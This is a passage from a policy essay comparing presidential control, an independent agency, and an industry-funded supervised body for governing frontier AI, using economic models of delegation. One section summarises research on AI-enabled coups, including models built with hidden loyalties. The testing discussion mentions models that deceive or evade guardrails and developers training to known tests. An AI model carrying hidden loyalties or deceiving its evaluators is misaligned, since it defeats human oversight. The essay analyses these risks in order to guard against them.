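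These events support the claim that a government can act fast. The government took a model used worldwide offline within hours, which no ordinary rulemaking could do. The events give less support to the claim that it will act well, since the evidence, as Anthropic describes it, was thin and the government published no detailed finding that anyone could check. The June order's voluntary process could not compel a company that disagreed, so officials instead used export law, which Congress had written for another purpose.

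In the autumn the administration relied more on promises. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says officials reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026).

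On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief. Hindustan Times lists Sacks, whose phone call had stopped the May order, as an external participant. The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The charter gives it until about 12 February 2027 to recommend what the government should do. At the meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

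The Force may still produce firmer measures. Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk (2026) reports that he is considering compulsory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI prosecutions and liaise with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the House bill on frontier AI, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

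### Presidential regulation

Meyer and Sitaraman give a scholarly version of Trahan's objection in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). They examine cases in which a president regulates the economy directly, using foreign affairs, national security or emergency powers in ways Congress did not explicitly plan. They distinguish this from Kagan's presidential administration, in which the president influences how agencies use their own powers. Presidents of both parties have regulated directly. Trump used emergency powers to impose tariffs, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, as the basis for rules on AI developers.

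Direct regulation attracts presidents because it faces fewer obstacles. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not require the president to do so, and courts have less scope to review the president's actions. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules. They also argue that being made by an elected president is not enough to make a decision democratic. Legislation requires compromise among representatives from across the country, whereas a president acting alone chooses which experts and interest groups to hear.

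Meyer and Sitaraman wrote before the events of June 2026, but *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies their argument to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which ended within weeks through informal negotiations. The comparison needs some care because the Commerce Department, an agency, sent the letter to Anthropic, and the White House only made a request to OpenAI. Still, both cases had the features that worry Meyer and Sitaraman: no published standard, no public comment, and an outcome that depended on private talks.

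Defenders can reply that Congress had years to pass something better, and until it did, a president who saw a serious danger could only use old powers or do nothing. This is a good reason for an emergency power, but a weak one for making every decision that way. Congress could let the government act at once but require it to publish its reasons soon afterwards, which would make the decision easier to challenge. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, also want Congress to provide stability at a time when policy depends on who last spoke to the president.

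### Political motives and elections

Some of the suspicion about the June directive came from an earlier quarrel. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If the government wanted to punish Anthropic, the directive was a very effective way to do it, particularly as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

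The best evidence against this reading is that the government restricted OpenAI too, less than two weeks later. But it treated the companies differently. OpenAI had a month of discussions and kept some customers, while Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening and kept none. One innocent explanation is that Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and neither can the next company deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon request. A company might give in on an unrelated matter to protect its next release, even if no official has threatened it.

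An upcoming election also gives a president a reason to permit a release that looks good this year but bad over ten years. If voters are frightened, the election can instead push the president toward tighter control. Before the May signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement urged him to require testing of advanced models, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought he might be tempted to try "AI populism" because his poll numbers were falling.

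This responsiveness appeals to supporters of elected control, who can argue that public anger may be the only force strong enough to overcome the companies' lobbying. But anger helps only if it is directed at the right problem, and a government that tightens limits on frontier models because voters dislike their electricity bills may choose poor limits.

Voters' power to dismiss the government is also limited. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. In November 2026 they gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, but that election could not remove any of the officials who had made the decisions in June. The Force's recommendations are due three months after the vote, so voters had to judge the administration's AI policy before they knew what it would be.

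### Using AI to stay in power

All of these objections assume that voters can eventually replace a bad government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) questions that assumption. Anyone seizing power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, and enough of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey him personally. Somebody could also build hidden loyalties into models that the army later adopts, or a small group might have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

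Government control of frontier AI makes some of these routes easier. Whoever decides which organisations may use the strongest models can deny them to opponents, journalists, courts and the legislature while using them freely. The approved list for GPT-5.6 was a mild example of this power. It lasted two weeks and there is no sign that officials abused it, but a longer-lasting list covering a much more capable model would be very useful to a government that wanted to stay in office.

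Davidson and colleagues think that executives with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could also attempt a coup, so leaving the companies alone does not remove the danger. A government may be the only institution strong enough to stop them. The risk of a coup is therefore mainly a reason not to let any single person decide who uses those systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several institutions, checking models for hidden loyalties, and building military systems that refuse illegal orders. A president could adopt all of these measures, but a later president could drop them if they rested only on an executive order.

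### Bargaining with foreign states

A country that limits its own developers may fall behind its rivals. It would lose less if they accepted similar limits, and only governments can make that kind of bargain. A regulator can agree on technical standards with its foreign counterparts, as bank supervisors do through the Basel Committee. But it can't offer to relax controls on chip exports in return for inspections, or use spies and satellites to check whether the other side is cheating.

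Altman has proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. The incentive works only for countries that need American models. China has its own, so it would have less to gain from joining and more reason to object to American leadership.

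After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology. These measures help prevent misunderstandings after an accident, but they do not limit what either country may train.

The official who could negotiate limits usually also wants his country to win. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because being first would help the United States deal with the other risks, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). CNN reports that Trump puts outpacing China above public concern about AI. If that is the government's view, it can always cite foreign rivalry as an excuse to relax a limit, much as competition gave Anthropic a reason to drop its pause pledge. Supporters of government control can answer that falling behind would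 do real harm, and that the person who weighs that harm against safety should be responsible for both.

### Choosing who decides

That answer treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Vickers (1985) showed in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* that choosing who makes a decision can change what a rival does, so you can benefit from appointing someone whose goals differ from your own.

His main example is competition between firms. Suppose two firms sell the same product and the profit on each unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. The numbers are only an illustration. The first firm hires a manager who likes sales for their own sake and values each unit at θ on top of its profit. This manager will produce

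q₁ = (12 + θ − q₂)/2

which is more than a manager who cares only about profit would produce. The second firm sees this coming and cuts its own output to avoid driving the price down further. The first firm then earns more profit than it would have if its manager had cared only about profit.

| Managers | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both care only about profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first firm's manager also likes sales (θ = 3) | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
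| Both managers like sales (θ = 2.4) | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

In the last row, each firm has chosen the best manager it can, given the other's choice, and both are worse off than if neither had tried it.

A country choosing who controls frontier AI is in a similar position. It might appoint somebody who wants to race harder than the country itself does, in the hope that its rival will give up. Whether this works depends on the sign of

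(effect of our speed on the rival's speed) × (effect of the rival's speed on us)

When a faster rival makes a country less safe, the best choice of leader depends on how the rival responds. If the rival slows down when the country speeds up, the country gains by appointing a leader who will race. If the rival speeds up too, the country does better with a leader more cautious than itself. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the rival speeds up, so appointing a leader who will race whatever happens leaves both countries less safe.

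It is hard to know which case describes the United States and China. Chinese leaders might respond to American caution by slowing down, or they might see a chance to catch up, and their response could change as the gap narrows. Sacks's argument about China assumes that it would not slow down.

An appointment also affects a rival only if the rival can see it and expects it to last. Chinese officials would learn little from the appointment of a cautious American regulator whom the president could easily overrule. To influence them this way, the president would have to give up some control over domestic limits, but could keep the power to negotiate with China.

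## The case for an independent agency

If a president gives up some control over domestic limits, they may also work better at home. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed this for central banks, finding that society can gain by handing monetary policy to somebody who dislikes inflation more than society does.

In Barro and Gordon's model, with a = 1 and b = 4, a central bank that shares society's preferences produces inflation of 4 and a loss of 8. Suppose the government instead appoints a governor who counts the cost of inflation at twice its true value. Her preferred rate is b/(2a), or 2, so the public expects 2 and gets it. Society's loss, measured by its own preferences, falls from 8 to 2. The public doesn't have to trust a promise of lower inflation, because the governor herself prefers it.

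The same kind of appointment works in the AI example, where the government released a failed model because the benefit of 10 exceeded the harm of 8. An official who counts harm at 1.5 times its true value would put the harm at 12 and block the release. The developer foresees this and does the safety work, so society gets 8 instead of 6.

The drawback is that, in unusual cases, the official blocks a release that would benefit society. Suppose a model occasionally fails despite the safety work, and releasing it would do harm of only 7. The official counts that harm as 10.5, more than the benefit of 10, and blocks the release, so society forgoes a net gain of 3. If such failures happen in a share f of releases, society gets 8 − 10f with this official and 6 with a government that always relents. Appointing the official is therefore worthwhile as long as f is below one in five.

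Rogoff found a similar trade-off. A central banker who cares more about inflation than society does keeps average inflation down but responds too weakly to large shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, so employment swings more than it should. The ideal official therefore gives inflation more weight than society does, but not unlimited weight. Caring slightly more about inflation than society does lowers it noticeably and barely harms the response to shocks, because that response was already about right. An official who cares only about inflation could respond to shocks much better by giving employment a little weight, and inflation would rise only very slightly.

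The official's unusual preferences matter only if the government that appointed her can't simply overrule or replace her whenever her decisions have painful effects.

### The parts of insulation

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defines an independent agency strictly. The agency must control its own policy instruments, its policymakers must have job security, and it must not need a new budget from the legislature every year. By this test, Tucker counts the Federal Reserve as independent but not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Federal Trade Commission, because Congress votes on their budgets annually.

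Officials whom the president cannot dismiss may still try to please him in the hope of reappointment, so long terms also help. Staggered terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a president who waits for vacancies appoints a majority only in the third year.

Separate funding protects the agency from the threat of a budget cut after an unpopular decision. A narrow mandate keeps it from granting requests to trade safety for other goals. If the law requires officials to consider national competitiveness as well as catastrophic risk, they can justify almost any release. Tucker adds that a specific objective makes appointments less political, because a new member has less room to change the policy.

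Requiring an agency to publish the reasons for its decisions makes private deals harder. An official who blocked a model in May and cleared it in June after a call from the White House would have to explain what had changed. Tucker also wants an agency to publish in advance the principles that will guide its discretion, so that outsiders can check its decisions against them.

These protections can fail if one is missing. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* cites an informal convention that the SEC's chair resigns when a new president takes office, regardless of the statutory term. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress, but it had a single director. After the 2016 election, President Trump's budget director took over as acting head, and the bureau's policies changed sharply. Tucker would give decisions to a committee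 whose members have equal votes, and would require two separate authorities to approve each appointment.

### Which decisions suit appointed experts

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed federal rules because Congress knows less about AI than the people building it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. That is a reason to hire experts, but a government department can do that too. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. He thinks the best reason for insulating an agency from politics is that it makes promises credible.

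In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, two articles from 2007 and 2008, Alesina and Tabellini give a broader account of which decisions should go to politicians and which to appointed experts. They assume that the two are equally able but want different things. In their model, a politician wants to do well enough to win re-election and gains nothing from doing better. An appointed expert wants peers and future employers to think highly of her ability, so she benefits from every improvement in her results.

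Results depend on ability, effort and luck, and observers see only the total. Let s be the variance of ability among possible officeholders and n the variance of luck. If winning office and having a reputation for ability are equally valuable, the reward for a little more effort is

- s/(s + n) for the expert
- about 0.4/√(s + n) for the politician

With s = 0.25 and n = 1, the expert's value is 0.2 and the politician's is 0.36, so the politician works harder. With s = 4, the values are 0.8 and 0.18, and the expert works much harder. When ability varies a lot, good results are strong evidence of ability, so the expert has more reason to produce them. The politician's chance of re-election then depends more on his ability, which he cannot change. Alesina and Tabellini expect ability to vary most in difficult tasks, and evaluating a frontier model is difficult.

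But luck matters a great deal with rare disasters. If n rises from 1 to 100 while s stays at 4, both rewards fall to about 0.04, and neither officeholder has much reason to try. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring does not favor either officeholder. They also observe that peers can judge technical work better than voters can. Other researchers could check whether an agency's tests were sound without waiting for a disaster, which restores some of the expert's advantage.

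An earlier version of the work, by Alesina and Tabellini (2003), has a longer list of criteria. Each row below gives a condition that favours an appointed expert, and its opposite favours a politician.

| Condition that favours an expert | Do limits on frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technical ability matters more than effort | Yes for testing models, but choosing an acceptable level of risk is not a technical task |
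| The public's future wishes are fairly certain, so flexibility matters less | No, because both opinion and the technology are changing quickly |
| Time inconsistency is a problem | Yes, for models that are worth making safer but useful enough to release anyway |
| A small, powerful group has a lot at stake | Yes, since five to ten firms would bear most of the limits |
| The decision does not depend on other policies or require compensation for losers | No, because limits interact with defence, chip exports and diplomacy |
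| Large groups of voters are not competing over who gains | Partly, since nearly everyone gains from preventing a catastrophe but not from slower automation |

The row on powerful groups is less favourable to an agency than it looks. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the expert works hard because future employers value success at the agency's stated task. A central banker has many possible employers, but an AI tester's best job offers may come from the companies she tests, which might prefer someone lenient.

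Alesina and Tabellini's 2007 article is more favorable to experts on redistribution than the earlier version. With three voters, a politician can win by giving two of them half the benefits each and the third nothing, which lets him put in less effort and still win. An expert would serve voters better if the law could instruct her to be fair. They cite India, where a non-political commission distributed money among the states more equitably than one made up of politicians and government members.

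When access to a powerful model is staged, a politician who chooses the first hundred customers can reward his supporters, whereas an agency could apply published criteria. Politicians are unlikely to give up this power willingly, because rewarding supporters helps them stay in office.

The criteria therefore favour dividing the work. British ministers choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Similarly, elected politicians could set the standard for AI models, compensate those who lose from it and negotiate with other countries, while an agency decided whether each model met the standard.

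### The agencies proposed for AI

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna called for a regulator similar to those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The two regulators are quite different models, because Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent agency, while the Federal Aviation Administration is not one.

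Khanna announced his planned Human Control Over AI Act later that month. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, its agency would license the training and deployment of models. It would also regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use, and auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Models that improve themselves would be illegal until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the self-improvement. These are strong powers, but Stan does not say whether the president could dismiss the people who held them.

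In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory third-party tests for AI models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could run them. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

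Agreeing to a power to block releases is a real concession from a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not stop a release. But Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. The draft set such a high threshold for blocking a model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power, and it let companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

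Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Copying the FAA would provide little of that protection, because the president could still dismiss the agency's head for refusing to help a favoured company.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They argue that no public body has the necessary technical and legal capacity, but a well-staffed government department could also supply it. Their agency's broad remit would make it harder to justify insulating it from political control. Tucker would give an independent agency several missions only if they were closely connected, each involved a problem of credible commitment, and combining them produced much better results. Model testing and data protection do not obviously meet those conditions.

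Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw regulatory review in the Obama White House, comes closest to proposing a truly independent agency. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he recommends a commission of about five members who could investigate companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He is undecided about licensing and industry funding. He sees a good argument in principle for independence, but doubts that Congress can still grant it after the Supreme Court's recent rulings.

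### Who can undo the delegation

If the government cannot keep a promise to block failed models, it may not keep a promise to leave the agency alone either. McCallum (1995) made this objection to contracts between governments and central banks in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He said such contracts "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. In the AI example, the agency blocks the failed model, but the government still sees a net gain of 2 from releasing it. A developer that expects the government to step in will skip the safety work, just as it did when the government made the decision itself.

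Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply that a delegation can be hard to undo because political institutions can slow the process, reduce what the government gains from it or prevent it. In the example, the government will leave the agency alone if these obstacles would reduce its gain from overturning the agency's decision by more than 2.

Giordani and Spagnolo consider the European Central Bank a credible case of delegation. A treaty guarantees its independence, so no single government can abolish it. An American statute offers less protection, but repealing it usually requires majorities in both houses and the president's signature. That takes months at best, and by then a blocked model may have lost much of its commercial value to newer rivals. A developer would therefore be unwise to plan a release expecting Congress to overturn the agency's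 decision.

This reply depends on how hard it is to undo the delegation, and there may be an easier way than repeal. If the president can dismiss the agency's heads at will, overturning a decision may lead to nothing worse than a few days of bad publicity. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly agree to respect the heads' job security even if the law did not require it. He admits that nobody could enforce the agreement, so it would have the same weakness as the promises that delegation is meant to replace.

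Taking back delegated power is also about equally hard whatever model is at stake, but the temptation to do it grows with the model's importance. A government might tolerate losing an ordinary product but overrule the agency for a model worth ten times as much, or one it thinks it needs to stay ahead of China. Insulation therefore protects an agency better from everyday commercial pressure than from pressure over the most powerful models.

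McCallum also objected that a central bank can resist the temptation to inflate. It can keep average inflation low and still respond to recessions, so it does not have to choose between commitment and flexibility. A sensible government could presumably show similar restraint with AI and would then not need an independent agency. But an official with a long term has more reason to resist temptation than a minister who will soon leave office.

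### A goal that outsiders can check

Tucker worries that voters cannot remove the people who run an independent agency. He would therefore make an agency independent only after wide public debate, and only if its purpose is clear enough for the legislature and the public to tell whether it is succeeding. Society's preferences must also be fairly stable, the agency's tools must be likely to work, and the agency must not make big choices about values or distribution.

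A central bank with an inflation target meets most of these conditions. Tucker contrasts it with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which must ensure that charges are "just and reasonable". A law requiring an AI agency to block "unacceptable risks", Amodei's phrase, would be just as vague. The agency would have to decide how much danger the public should tolerate, and nobody could show that it had decided wrongly.

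Tucker's work on financial stability suggests a way around the problem. He recommended a standard of resilience because nobody had proposed a monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle. Politicians would decide how much stress the financial system must withstand, and the agency would make sure it did. For AI, Congress might require a model's safeguards to survive a set number of hours of expert attack, or an agent to stay inside a sealed environment throughout a set number of trials. Outside experts could repeat these tests and dispute the results.

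Such a law would make the agency accountable for the tests, but the tests might not measure the danger. An insulated agency could then meet its target and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's own thresholds proved ambiguous, and Congress is unlikely to choose better ones on its first attempt.

The condition on stable preferences is easier to meet if the mandate is narrow. Tucker observes that nobody seriously calls for more financial crises, whereas opinion on environmental policy is badly divided. AI policy includes both kinds of question. Very few people want companies to release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. But people disagree about how fast AI should replace workers and whether anyone should build superintelligence, so on Tucker's view elected politicians should keep control of those decisions.

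His conditions also bar an independent agency from bringing criminal prosecutions or imposing ruinous fines, so prosecutors and courts would have to handle the criminal penalties in Khanna's bill. It is harder to decide whether the agency should be able to issue stop orders. A long enough order could ruin a company that depends on one model, but without that power the agency would have little to threaten a developer with.

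### An agency that blocks too much

An official chosen because she worries more than the public does will sometimes reject things she should approve. Amodei complains that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or are unsafe. Critics of nuclear regulators make similar complaints. Amodei thinks too little regulation is the greater danger for AI models themselves. Still, even a one-year review would be very long by the AI industry's standards.

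Officials can also have personal reasons to be too cautious. They can be blamed if a model they approved causes a disaster, but they are less likely to be blamed for blocking a model that would have helped patients, because nobody can identify those patients. Companies would lobby hard against delays, which might correct some of this bias. The same problem arises at the US Food and Drug Administration, which is part of a government department, but an independent agency's insulation from politicians makes an overcautious official harder to replace.

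The government could choose somebody less strict. In the AI example, an official who counts harm at 1.3 times its true value still blocks the model that does harm of 8, because she counts it as 10.4, which is more than 10. She releases the one that does harm of 7, because she counts it as only 9.1. But no interview or confirmation hearing can reveal whether a candidate would count harm at 1.3 or 1.5 times its true value.

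Giving an agency better instructions may therefore be safer than appointing an official with unusual preferences. Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that, in a simple model of monetary policy, adjusting the inflation target works better than appointing an unusually inflation-averse central banker, as Rogoff proposed. If a central bank tends to overshoot its target by two percentage points, the government can set the target two points below the rate it wants. Average inflation then matches that rate, and the bank still responds properly to shocks.

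Congress could similarly tell an agency to give harm the same weight society does, but to allow a failed model only if its benefits exceed its harm by more than 2.5. The agency would block the model with a net benefit of 2 and release the one with a net benefit of 3. Lawmakers could debate this margin openly and change it if it proved too strict, which they could not do with an official's private preferences.

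Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, found that a tough official can still be useful if the temptation varies and the government cannot write instructions for every circumstance. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because each model brings different benefits and dangers, many of which Congress will not have foreseen. A statute could let elected politicians openly override the agency when it blocks a valuable model by mistake, but developers would then have a reason to lobby for an override instead of doing the safety work.

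## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

An independent agency would have to recruit the same engineers as the laboratories. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a good one earns roughly $1 million a year, which he notes is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He proposes giving the work to a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The heads of several AI companies also support the idea, and their support is a reason to examine it carefully.

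### How FINRA regulates brokers

A firm that wants to trade shares for the American public generally has to join FINRA. Members pay fees that depend mainly on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume, so FINRA does not need money from Congress. According to Thomas, its board has 12 public governors, who are not allowed to have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

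FINRA writes rules that bind its members like law, but its supervisor, the SEC, has to approve new ones. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement staff bring charges. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing inside FINRA and can appeal to an internal council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. Frazier (2026) points out in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that expulsion can put a firm out of business, because most brokers cannot operate without membership.

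FINRA's record as an enforcer is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could use that label to warn investors about high-risk brokers, though SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises firms that litigate over securities, but FINRA's decision not to use the label at all that year still invites suspicion.

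### One model under Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. He gave up that job in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* sets out the plan.

The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each, and a model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class". Unlike a count of training operations, this test would include small but dangerous models and exclude large but mediocre ones. But a developer can run the benchmarks only on an existing model, so the designation comes too late to govern most of the training. A developer whose model qualifies also becomes a "Frontier Lab", which the body encourages to publish technical details,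 vet important staff and protect its computers against theft.

The developer then shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, so a developer could technically comply by handing it over the day before. Testers measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harms. They work with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security is involved. They also check whether the model is deceptive or tries to get around safety guardrails, and whether people can read its reasoning.

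The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the developers when writing them, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis wants the body to become skilled enough to write its own secret tests.

While the system is voluntary, a developer can still release a model that does badly on the tests. Hassabis says that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests have proved effective and robust, after which every model, including foreign models and those with published weights, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He does not say who would decide that the tests are good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Kahn's readers that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing.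 Without one, developers might agree to the plan now and find fault with the tests whenever the compulsory stage approaches.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He spends only half a sentence on this power, though it is more ambitious than anything in the testing scheme.

### What became of the Treasury's plan

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, in an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In June, Google adopted the structure in its policy framework and called the body a "FARO". Google also wanted countries to eventually test their own companies' models and accept one another's approvals. Hassabis followed in July, telling Axios that he wanted the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

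A few days later, news broke that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator of this kind, which would report to the SEC. According to Eastland and Cook, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies tired of improvised federal orders. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Even David Sacks, who had helped stop the modest executive order in May, thought the general idea was better than direct government regulation.

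The government's part in the scheme then shrank. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies now planned to launch the authority without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided.

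Stan does not say whether the draft order was Bessent's plan. By early October, Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The White House pursued the voluntary accord of 29 September instead. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies had promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, carries the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

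The companies were therefore preparing something like FINRA, but without a government supervisor like the SEC. Companies would not have to join, and could leave if they disliked a decision. Rivals that agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas thinks only legislation can fully solve these problems, although the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability, and could require companies that sell to the government to follow the resulting standards.

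### Talent, speed and money

The supervised version has advantages. It could pay market salaries, and Thomas proposes that developers lend staff to the committees that draft its rules. He also wants each developer to name safety officers, who would need a licence from the body to sign off on important tests. An officer who refused to sign would have colleagues at other companies and a licence that remained useful after leaving. This might protect honest employees better than adding to a company's safety policy.

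Developers know their own systems, so they can write detailed rules faster than a government agency that has to learn about those systems first. But they have no obvious reason to keep writing rules. Thomas expects that an industry body left alone would produce one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

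That threat works only if the agency could write a tolerable rule. Without experts it couldn't, and the developers could send it a weak proposal and wait. But hiring experts would remove part of the reason for using a private body. Thomas proposes building the supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, which would need fewer specialists to check rules than to write and enforce all of them. This is plausible, but CAISI would still have to hire those specialists at government salaries.

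Industry funding would free the body from annual budget fights in Congress. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same freedom over money, pay and procedure, but says it has never fully done so. By contrast, he says, it has repeatedly given that freedom to self-regulatory organisations, including those for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Congress came closer than he suggests with the Federal Reserve, which funds itself and sets its own salaries. Still, the House bill on frontier AI dropped the higher pay for technical experts that an earlier draft included, which gives his pessimism some support.

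### When the regulated pay

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the business to a competitor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

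The analogy to rating agencies fits some proposals better than others. A broker cannot punish FINRA by taking its fees to a competitor, because FINRA has none. The auditors in the White House accord are much closer to the rating agencies, since each company hires its own.

Proposals for competing private regulators face the same difficulty. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these firms but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can revoke the licence of one that performs badly. In Dean Ball's voluntary version, a developer certified by a licensed private body gets protection from some lawsuits over its customers'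 misuse of its models.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, began with a similar idea. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Such a defence gives developers a good reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier's certificate more valuable and reduces an injured person's chance to show in court that the certifier was wrong.

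A small calculation shows why competition may work badly at the frontier. Suppose a private regulator has n clients of equal value. One of them has a model that ought to fail. If the regulator fails it, that client leaves and n − 1 remain. If the regulator passes it, the government discovers this with probability c and cancels the licence, so on average the regulator keeps (1 − c)n clients. It does better by being honest only if

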